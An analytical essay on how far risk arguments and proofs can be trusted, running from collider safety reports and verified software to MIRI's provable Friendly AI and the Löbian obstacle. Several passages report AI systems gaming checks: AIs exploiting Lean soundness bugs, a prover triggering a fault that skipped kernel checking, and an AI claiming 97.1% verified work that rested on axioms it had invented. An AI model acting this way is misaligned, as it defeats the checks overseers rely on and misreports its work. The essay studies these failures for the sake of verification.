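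Dar, De Rújula and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, and new stars would absorb them as they formed. Dangerous strangelets would destroy those stars in explosions that astronomers could see. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, so the physicists could estimate the maximum number of dangerous strangelets and, from that, derive the figure of less than two in a billion per year for the risk from the collider.

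Ord and colleagues estimated a 0.3% chance of a mistake by assuming that any of the 30 or so steps could go wrong. Even if only one step could be wrong, with a 1-in-10,000 chance, the chance of a mistake would still be 50,000 times as large as the calculated risk. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in 2004 that different versions of the paper gave the probabilities incorrectly. These may have been typing errors, but they were in the figures that the public was supposed to rely on.

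The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed the more serious problem in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Arguments from the Earth's survival ignored a selection effect. If natural accidents often destroyed planets, the only people left would live on planets that had been lucky, and they might wrongly conclude from their own planet's survival that such accidents were rare.

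Tegmark and Bostrom also found a way around the problem. If planets rarely lasted long, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that destruction is rare. With this correction, they put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than their original limit. However, the new figure depends on a model of how often planets form and on reasoning about where observers should expect to find themselves, either of which could be wrong.

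The gap matters most for the fear that a collision could trigger a change in empty space that spreads at the speed of light, because nobody could observe such a change from a safe distance. It matters less for the strangelet calculation, which relied partly on exploding stars that people can see without being harmed. Even so, Ord and colleagues had good reason to treat the episode as a warning. Competent physicists had written a report about a possible end of the world, other physicists had read it, and the collider had run for five years before anyone fixed the gap in the reasoning.

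Physicists also had to revise their safety argument about black holes. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes what happened next. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could make black holes. A 2003 CERN report replied that they would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether the process was real, and CERN commissioned a new analysis that did not depend on it.

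Johnson, a law professor, suspects that the physicists decided on the answer first and then kept looking for reasons to support it. A more charitable reading is that they improved the argument whenever someone found a weakness, as scientists should. Either way, people found serious gaps in at least two of the few safety arguments about colliders, which would be surprising if such arguments had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. Neither gap turned out to hide a danger.

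Ordinary engineering checks at CERN were fallible too. During a test in 2007, one of the new collider's magnet units burst because its designers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces, which four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed.

### When the prediction was badly wrong

Famous failures can show what kinds of mistake capable people miss, but they can't provide an error rate, since historians don't keep a list of all the forecasts that came out right. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

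Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the underlying physics but ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which turned out to supply most of the energy. They were some of the best physicists in the world, and they knew the test was dangerous.

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was even further out, and the error was in his theory. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper estimate of 40 million. Smaller theoretical mistakes can also last for decades. Biologists believed for over 30 years that human cells had 48 chromosomes, even though anyone with a good enough microscope could have counted 46.

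The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which a stated risk can be compared with a long record. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100. Over the whole program, NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles with their crews. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engineers were much closer, but in a 2011 retrospective, NASA analysts put the risk on the earliest flights at about 1 in 10. The managers' figure had little analysis behind it, so it is better evidence about wishful thinking than about careful arguments. The engineers' error is more worrying because they knew the shuttle well and still underestimated the risk of the early flights by a factor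 of about ten.

A long and expensive risk assessment can also be carelessly done. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the aircraft was acceptably safe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe. The people who prepared BAE's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, since it had flown for over 30 years, and had left many of the hazards on their own list unresolved.

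### Is science's track record the right comparison?

Some people think that past failures are weak evidence about a good argument today. The LessWrong user komponisto argued this in *Advancing Certainty* (2010). Eliezer Yudkowsky had written that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto thought this test was misleading because people imagine talking for months, when anyone would get tired and slip up. Komponisto suggested that they instead imagine entering everything they know into a computer that prints all million answers in a few seconds.

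Komponisto argued that a doubt, like any other belief, needs a reason, and that it is not enough to say science has been wrong before. Once physicists understand where Kelvin went wrong, they can avoid the same mistake, so nineteenth-century failures are no longer a fair guide to how reliable physics is now. Komponisto compared this to a programmer fixing bugs. Fear of overconfidence can also lead people to take a far-fetched danger seriously when there is no evidence for it.

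Scott Alexander replied in the comments on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that a modern physicist who has learned from Kelvin's mistakes belongs in the same group as earlier scientists who had learned from their predecessors' mistakes. Those scientists, who may well have included Kelvin, were still sometimes wrong. Alexander suggested comparing how well the best physicists of 1850 predicted the physics of 1900 with how well those of 1950 predicted the physics of 2000. If the later group did better, today's physicists could reasonably expect to do better still. He also admitted that he had just taken a quiz and got two of ten questions wrong when he was 96% sure of his answers.

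Some questions are easy enough to justify extreme confidence. Another commenter pointed out that someone with a calculator could probably go through the first thousand odd numbers, say whether each was prime, and make at most one mistake. But it is hard to know which questions are this easy. Checking whether 53 is prime takes a few seconds and uses a method that has worked countless times. A safety argument for a new kind of machine has no such record, and it usually relies on many assumptions that nobody can check so quickly.

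Nobody seems to have run Alexander's comparison, but other evidence bears on whether researchers learn from past mistakes. When Bailey left out measurements made before 2000, extreme disagreements did not become less common in most fields. The main exception was the study of long-lived particles, where newer results agreed much better, although he could not tell whether physicists had become more accurate or were just using more similar experiments. Outside physics, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and tested whether repeating the same analysis on the same data gave the published result. It did so more often for newer papers and for papers in journals that required authors to share their data.

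Komponisto was therefore right that researchers can reduce their error rate, and an assessor who has fixed a known problem should get credit for it. But the best laboratories in Bailey's study were well practised at measuring familiar things and regularly compared their results, and about one result in a thousand still fell far outside its stated uncertainty. For a long argument about a new danger, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw looks optimistic, and a few per cent is easier to defend. Anyone who uses a much lower figure should be able to explain why their argument is more reliable than those measurements.

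## How far can a mathematical proof be trusted?

Anyone with enough patience can check every step of a mathematical proof, so proof seems like the best way to reduce these error rates. But even a valid proof shows that a system is safe only if the theorem expresses what people meant and its assumptions hold for the real system. Cryptographers, who design codes to keep messages secret, have had trouble with both of these conditions and with the validity of the proofs themselves.

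In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently read messages in his encryption system without the key could also efficiently split very large numbers into their prime factors. Mathematicians believe such factoring is very hard, so people called the system "provably secure". MIRI's post on proofs recounts that Ron Rivest soon pointed out a much easier attack, which was to trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's proof was still valid, but his theorem didn't cover that kind of attack. The claim of security also relied on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. And it treated encryption as pure mathematics, although attackers can sometimes break a code by measuring the power a real computer draws or the radiation it gives off.

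Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and her colleagues published a new kind of digital signature, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later another team showed that it was easy to break. The proof was only four pages long, and nobody had noticed the error in it.

### How often are proofs wrong?

Nobody has systematically measured how often published proofs are wrong, so Gwern collected anecdotes about flawed proofs. Gwern found far more cases where the theorem was true and somebody could repair the proof later than cases where the theorem was also false, and summed up the pattern as "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right."

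Even David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, published papers full of errors. When publishers wanted to reprint them for his birthday, they hired a young mathematician, Olga Taussky-Todd, to correct them. It took her three years, but she corrected all but one without any major change to the theorems. The exception was a late paper in which Hilbert claimed to have proved a famous conjecture about infinite sets.

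False theorems can also go undetected for decades. Josip Plemelj published a solution to one of Hilbert's problems in 1908 and died in 1967 still believing it. Another mathematician found a counterexample in 1989.

The error rates people quote are guesses, and they vary widely. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed mathematics papers, thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. A friend of Anders Sandberg's guessed that about 1% of papers were seriously flawed, and an acquaintance of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport guessed one in 333. They may not have been counting the same thing, since one mathematician may call a gap in a proof an error while another considers it a step too obvious to write down.

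Anecdotes are also a poor guide to the ratio of true to false theorems. A wrong proof of a true theorem is hard to notice because no counterexample will turn up, so there are probably many more such proofs than Gwern could find. But a false theorem looks like a true one until somebody refutes it.

If safety proofs followed the same pattern, most flawed ones would still have true conclusions, and the risk if the argument fails, P(X|¬A), would be low. But mathematicians mostly try to prove things they already have good reason to believe, and years of experience give them a sense of what is likely to be true. Sandberg suspected this sense works only in fields where people have trained it, and he saw no sign of it in risk assessment.

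Extrapolating from a pattern can fail within mathematics too. Topologists once found that certain unusual shapes exist in the first five dimensions where they might occur, and built a large body of conjectures on the assumption that the pattern would continue. Three mathematicians then proved that no such shapes exist from the seventh of these dimensions onwards. The designers of a new machine have much less experience to go on than those topologists had.

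### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs. Suppose someone wants to use Lean, a popular proof assistant, to prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. They first write the theorem in Lean's formal language, where words like "odd" have exact definitions. Then they, or an AI, write the proof, mostly using *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this expression". Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof in a much simpler language. Finally, a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows the rules of logic.

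Most of Lean's code can contain bugs without doing much harm. According to Lean's documentation, a faulty tactic doesn't threaten the system's reliability, because the kernel still has to check any proof the tactic produces.

Machine checking also changes how the risk of error grows with a proof's length. In the strangelet calculation, each of around 30 steps added a small chance of a mistake. In a 2005 message that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky argued that a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, as long as the logical system contains no contradiction.

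Longer calculations give the hardware more time to go wrong. Stray particles occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory. The mathematician Thomas Hales, whom Gwern quotes, estimated that one 77-hour calculation should have suffered about 40 such errors. Mathematicians ran it about five times and got identical results, so repeating a calculation seems to be a good remedy.

Someone who relies on a Lean proof still has to trust the rules of logic, the kernel, the computer, and the *compiler* that translated the kernel's source code into machine instructions. They also have to trust that the formal statement means what they think it means.

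The compiler matters even more when a proof skips the kernel's step-by-step check. Checking a long calculation that way can be very slow, so Lean has an optional command that runs the calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accepts the answer. In October 2025, *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) used this command to prove that a certain number equalled 1. The kernel did the same calculation and correctly got 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. The two results contradict each other, and anyone can prove any statement from a contradiction. A developer fixed the bug within five hours.

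### Bugs in the checker

A bug that lets the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction is called a *soundness bug*. Such bugs are "rare but not entirely non-existent", according to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large collaboration that used Lean. They became less rare in 2026, when release notes from Lean (2026) announced fixes for five ways to prove a contradiction between July and September. AI systems had helped people find or exploit all five.

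The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture, the claim that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always get to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. But the disproof was bogus, and three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

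Surprisingly, both checkers failed. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's developers, who explain that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. It contained an invalid expression in a place that Lean's kernel never inspected, and a week-old version of nanoda, Bailey's checker, wrongly accepted that kind of expression. The nanoda bug had already been fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report.

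A second checker, like a second safety argument, helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Independence is a reasonable assumption for honest mistakes, but not when a person or an AI keeps searching for a flawed proof that both checkers will accept.

A third checker might not have helped. Researchers wrote one in Lean itself so they could prove it correct, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already uncovered one soundness bug. But they based the checker on the official kernel, so it had the Collatz bug too.

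These bugs give little reason to doubt proofs that people write in good faith. According to Lean's September notes, the latest three require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust. Those sources include AIs that write proofs. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said of the Collatz case that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (Openwall, 2026).

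An AI's invalid proof may appear to pass even without a bug in the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes "proofs" by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B that triggered a fault in an older version of Lean. The fault made Lean drop the theorem before the kernel checked it, without the usual warning that the proof was incomplete.

In another case, researchers used AI to verify cryptographic software and instructed it not to cheat. The AI reported that it had finished 97.1% of one library. According to *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on *axioms*, statements accepted without proof, that the AI had invented. The researchers replaced the instructions with automatic checks.

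### How people checked the AI proofs of 2026

When AI systems began to produce many proofs of important open problems, mathematicians needed a way to check them that accounted for possible tricks. Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends a tool called Comparator for high-risk cases, such as "unaligned AI".

Someone first writes the theorem in a trusted environment, where the AI can't alter it. Comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, in case the proof contains malicious code. It exports the finished proof as plain data, and the whole proof is rechecked outside the sandbox by Lean's kernel, by a separate checker, or by both. Comparator also confirms that the AI proved the original theorem, not an easier one with the same name.

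noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how this worked for one release of ten results in 2026. The checks included Comparator and an independent kernel, and anyone could repeat them by following the published instructions. The release also came with a list of its twelve main theorems and the axioms behind each. A mathematician who wanted to know what the AI had proved could read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument.

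This procedure isn't perfect, since the Collatz bug could get past Comparator when it used only Lean's kernel. But a proof that passes several up-to-date checkers is much less likely to contain an invalid step than one that a few referees have read. Checkers can't verify that the twelve statements express what mathematicians meant by the original problems, so a person has to read them.

### Does the theorem say what people meant?

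A specification can leave out something important, as the lift rule did when it allowed the doors to close on somebody's hand. If the specification for a program that sorts names requires only that its output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

Formal languages have their own pitfalls. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks exactly like the one in a textbook but means something else.

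*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 161 problems from a test of how well AI systems write verified programs. Each problem came with a formal specification, and some of the specifications were wrong. One way to catch such errors is to have an AI write its own specification from the plain-language description and then try to prove that the two are equivalent. In seven runs, the AI proved equivalence even though the original specification was flawed, so a valid proof did not show that the specification was correct. In three of these runs the AI had made the same mistake as the original, in two it had reused a faulty piece of the original, and in the other two both specifications demanded something that no program could do for certain inputs.

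The problem sets used to test AI mathematicians have similar defects. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists theorems that are false as stated, original problems ambiguous enough to formalize in several ways, and badly written statements that Lean's automatic tools can prove trivially.

These errors are easiest to catch when many people know what the statement should mean. Mathematicians had discussed the famous open problems for decades before an AI solved them, so a wrong formal version would probably look odd to an expert. Only a handful of people may read the specification for a new safety system, and a specification of good goals for an AI would be even harder to check.

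### Bugs in verified software

Engineers have been verifying software long enough for researchers to study the bugs that remain. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three verified systems for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. The rules that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program correctly. All three systems had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers still found 16 bugs.

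| Where the bug was | Number of bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | 2 | One specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| The verified rules for keeping copies consistent | 0 | |

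The bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions. One system used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that sometimes loses or repeats messages. A single lost message could prevent users of one server from ever seeing an update.

The zero is the most impressive number in the table, because Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for errors in the verified rules, and well-established systems without proofs have many such errors. But they studied only three research prototypes, and they left out bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier.

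In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each with several compilers, and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. They found and reported more than 325 bugs this way, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

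That included CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover. Two more arose because the description of one type of processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, although another program caught the resulting error. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. They also found no bugs in the stage of CompCert that rearranges a program to make it faster, though every other compiler had bugs in that stage.

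Cryptographic libraries are a harder test, since many people depend on them and attackers look for mistakes. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen flaws in two libraries from Cryspen, a company that specializes in verified cryptography. Nine were in code without proofs, including one that caused decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

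Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains three of those four. In one specification, somebody had copied a rounding constant from a neighbouring function, so decompressing zero could give 832. Another specification left out a step of the encryption. The program was correct in both places, so a completed proof attempt would have exposed the disagreement. Nobody had completed one, because the default settings made the proof software accept the relevant parts without checking them. For the same reason, nobody noticed that a file listed in the documentation as fully verified contained a supporting claim that numbers that could reach 4,095 never exceeded 1.

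Cryspen's chief scientist wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. That claim is defensible if "code" means the program and not its specification, but users who read "fully verified" would reasonably assume that somebody had run the proof.

Bhargavan also reported the record of HACL*, an older verified library that he helped create and that Firefox uses. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with the 135,000 lines produced by the verified part. Bhargavan has an interest in the outcome, but his figures fit what the independent studies found.

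Verification also catches mistakes that normal use would miss. While trying to prove that a program for SHA-3, a standard way of computing a short fingerprint of a file, was correct, researchers found that it produced a few wrong bytes when it delivered its output in several unequal pieces. Most users request the output all at once, which doesn't trigger the bug. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) also reports that the program's developers found the same bug independently by comparing its output with another program's.

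Machine checking removes nearly all errors in the calculation, provided that somebody runs the check, but it does much less to remove errors in the model. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a safety proof covers only a mathematical description of the program running. As with the lift's door sensor, people have to examine the real system to find out whether it matches that description. A theorem about whole numbers has no such gap, because it doesn't describe a real system. The ability to prove the hardest theorems in mathematics is therefore only part of what an AI needs to prove that a machine is safe.

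## What could a proof of Friendly AI have established?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted proofs because he expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code many times, with each version designing the next. A mistake in any rewrite could change the AI's goals, and later versions, acting on the changed goals, might not restore the original ones.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He would probably refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI with good goals should likewise want to keep them, provided that it can correctly predict the effects of rewriting itself. The danger is that it changes its goals by accident and then protects the new ones for the same reason.

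The paper suggests that an AI may need to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophic one. If each change independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of surviving 10,000 changes and almost no chance of surviving a million. For a 99% chance of surviving a million changes, the risk per change would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

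Testing could hardly establish a figure that low. Being 95% confident of it would take about 300 million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the real rewrites, each of which is new. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post that introduced a technical paper, Yudkowsky rejected testing because an AI's average score on a set of test problems is little evidence of whether one particular change will ruin the part of the code that represents its goals.

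The example assumes the risk is the same at every rewrite, which may be too pessimistic. A more capable AI might check its work better, and it could also make fewer changes. If the first rewrite had a 1% chance of going wrong, and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2% however many rewrites followed. But somebody would need a good reason to believe the risk falls that fast, and proof seemed to offer a way to avoid relying on that assumption.

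### What the proof would cover

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2005) defined Friendliness as an *invariant* that one can prove a self-improving AI obeys. An invariant is a property that stays the same while other things change. For example, shuffling a pack of cards changes their order but not their number.

Each version of the AI would install a successor only after proving that the successor had the property and that it would apply the same test to its own successor. If the first version had the property, every later version would have it too.

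Engineers already used proofs in a similar way for computer chips, which are hard to repair once sold. In a September 2005 message that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky noted that no known program could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe. But people could choose useful intermediate results, called *lemmas*, and a program could then check the whole proof. He hoped an AI could reason at least as well as a human mathematician and so manage such proofs for its own rewrites.

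These proofs were meant to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, given what it knew, but not that everything it did would turn out well. Similarly, someone inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could see that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones, but not that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought such a guarantee was realistic because code runs on a chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world. An AI whose plan fails can try another, but one that has lost its original goals has no reason to.

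Michael Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, described the aims of the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013) in much the same way. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. The institute wanted the AI's goals to stay within certain bounds and did not need to predict its thoughts or actions. Wilson thought this was probably possible with unlimited computing power. He wrote that the critical question was whether it was possible on a real computer, and that he knew of nobody else working on it.

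### Many risks or one

Machine-checked proofs would stop the risk from building up with each rewrite. Yudkowsky noted that in a consistent system they have "no independent sources of failure", however long they are. All the steps would still share the risk that the axioms are false of the real machine, the specification is wrong, or the program that checks the proofs has a bug.

Let *q* be the chance that at least one of these is wrong. The proofs then can't guarantee a chance of success above 1 − *q*, however many steps they contain. The table compares an AI that has an independent 1 in 10,000 risk at each rewrite with one that proves each rewrite safe but has a 5% chance of a flaw shared by all its proofs. Both figures are illustrative.

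| Number of rewrites | Chance that the goals survive, with independent risks | Guaranteed chance of success, with proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 95% |

The comparison is a little unfair to proof. The middle column leaves out the possibility that an AI that rewrites itself without proofs may also have the wrong goals from the start. The last column is only a minimum, since an AI may turn out well despite a mistake in its specification.

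Bugs in the checker complicate this slightly, because an AI that produces more proofs is more likely to hit on a rare bug, and one determined to get a rewrite approved might search for one. AI systems have already helped people find such bugs in Lean. But the chance that a bug lets a bad rewrite through can't exceed the chance that the checker has a bug, so *q* still covers it.

The specification is harder to get right. In his January 2005 message, Yudkowsky gave the example of AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an AI that maximizes a reward signal. Suppose its builders prove that it will always maximize its "reward channel", by which they mean a big green button that people press. The AI might redefine the channel as a counter in its own memory, which it can increase at any time. The theorem would still be true, but the builders "would have proved something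 unhelpful". Even if the AI kept to Hutter's definition, it would do anything to keep the reward high, whatever happened to people.

Yudkowsky considered proving that the AI obeys its invariant only part of the job. Researchers also had to intend something good and find a way to translate that intention into an invariant. He wanted the AI to help by examining how its programmers had come to write the specification and reporting anything a person would call a mistake. He hoped it could confirm with "say, 90% probability" that the specification matched their intentions.

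If 90% confidence that the goals are right is the best anyone can do, perfect proofs would still leave a 10% chance that the goals are wrong. Cutting the chance of an error in the proofs from 1% to 1 in 10,000 would raise the guaranteed chance of success only from about 89% to about 90%.

An AI proven to keep its goals would also keep a mistaken goal as reliably as a good one. Some critics preferred an AI that people could correct along the way by telling it to stop when it did something wrong. Yudkowsky and his co-authors also opposed giving an AI a permanent list of moral rules. They pointed out that an AI with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI could instead do what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knew. That would let its moral views improve, but the builders would still have to specify the procedure correctly.

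Yudkowsky expected to deal with hardware faults by calculation. He wanted a design that could survive any single flipped bit, and he admired the engineer Eric Drexler's analysis of a tiny mechanical logic unit, which gave a failure probability of 10<sup>-64</sup>. Like the figure in any safety report, that probability covers only the failures included in the model.

### Can an AI trust its own proofs?

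An AI that relied on proofs would also have to trust the proofs of its successors. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to switch on a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The first AI can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of things that the first AI can't. It could try to reason more generally that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

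If both AIs use the same axioms, the first AI would have to prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic can't even prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. Martin Löb extended this result in 1955, showing that such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. An AI that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could therefore prove anything, including that a harmful action was safe.

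The AI could trust a successor with weaker axioms. But that successor would need a successor with weaker axioms still, and each generation could prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in their 2013 paper. They called agents that approve very similar successors *tiling agents* because, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, each one makes a similar or slightly better version of itself in a repeating pattern. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some simple settings. They described their extension to an AI that reasons with probabilities as "very crude", and left open how such an AI should decide whether to modify itself. Yudkowsky also warned that nobody had reviewed the draft, so it might contain mathematical errors.

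Even a perfect solution would have been a theorem about an idealized reasoner. Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it with describing a machine that plays perfect chess using infinite computing power. Describing such a machine is far from building Deep Blue, he argued, but someone who can't describe it is probably confused about chess. He admitted he couldn't be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI.

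One commenter argued that work on any one model of a self-improving AI would probably turn out to be irrelevant, because there are so many possible models. Researchers could just as well model the AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise model at least lets people say exactly what is missing from it.

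Later work gives some support to both. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. A theorem that had seemed to threaten self-improving AI in general was therefore a problem only for a particular kind. But Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would keep their goals. *Understanding Trust* sketches some conditions under which agents that choose actions by expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by likelihood) would keep their properties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport were still working on the question that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had made precise twelve years earlier.

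### Did anyone promise certainty?

Many people took the talk of proof as a promise that a Friendly AI would certainly be safe. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post about the Singularity Institute, objected that the institute's eventual proof of friendliness "may simply be wrong". The post pointed out that Yudkowsky often wrote about *logical uncertainty*, the idea that people should give probabilities even to purely mathematical claims, and argued that this idea applied to his own proofs.

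Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never sought perfect safety. He was concerned that any plan with an independent risk at each rewrite would almost certainly fail across a billion rewrites. He argued that someone who settled for a plan that sounded 40% likely to work would never examine it closely enough to find that its real chance was about zero.

Writing for MIRI in 2013, its executive director Luke Muehlhauser warned that neither the specification nor the proof could be certain. He expected a specification of friendliness to be much harder to write than one for ordinary safety or security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". He thought proofs would still give people more confidence than they could otherwise have, and would complement testing. MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AI. One possibility was to verify only the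 top layer, which would control the rest.

Muehlhauser was less modest about an AI without a proof: "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." The risk that accumulates over repeated rewrites is a reason to worry about such an AI, but it doesn't justify "definitely". The risk from each rewrite might shrink as the AI improved, or the AI might need far fewer than a million rewrites.

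Muehlhauser also looked into whether Yudkowsky had ever promised a "provably Friendly" AI, as people often said. He couldn't find the phrase in Yudkowsky's writing. He thought that if Yudkowsky had used it, he had probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase because so many people misunderstood it.

A reader then sent Muehlhauser several passages that could have caused the confusion, and he added them in October 2014. In an October 2008 post, Yudkowsky had written "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. That December he had called for "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" and said he could see no other way to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser also added the September 2005 message about proofs of ten thousand steps, which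 he considered the clearest account of what Yudkowsky usually meant. In it, Yudkowsky says that the important thing about proof is "not that it’s certain".

Yudkowsky's message from January 2005 fits Muehlhauser's reading less well. In it, he asked for a model of the AI that put "essentially *all*" of the probability on Friendly outcomes, which sounds like a claim about the physical world. But he made this conditional on the chips working as designed. He also warned about unhelpful theorems and hoped for only 90% confidence in the specification. The critics were right that he sometimes wrote as if near-certainty were the goal, but he had not overlooked the ways a proof could mislead.

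Critics also complained that the institute kept changing its reasons for working on proofs. They had understood that it wanted proofs because nobody would get a second try at a self-improving AI. When they asked why it did not study testing or fail-safes instead, its staff said that logic was a convenient language for simple models, and that testing required more knowledge of the eventual system than anyone had. One critic found it suspicious that the reasons had changed while the research stayed the same. The earlier and later reasons are compatible, though, since simple models might be a first step towards proofs about a real system.

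Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he called it lethally difficult to give an AI safe goals, and explained that he meant existing techniques could not meet even a standard far lower than "'provable' alignment" or absolute certainty.

Others, including the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, doubted that proofs suited this kind of system at all. Wilson quotes his objection in *Loosemore's Proposal* (2005): "Proofs are for mathematicians". Loosemore compared asking for a proof about an advanced AI's behaviour to asking for one that no tree could ever evolve to have a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson answered that people could verify an AI only if it resembled ordinary software more than a living thing.

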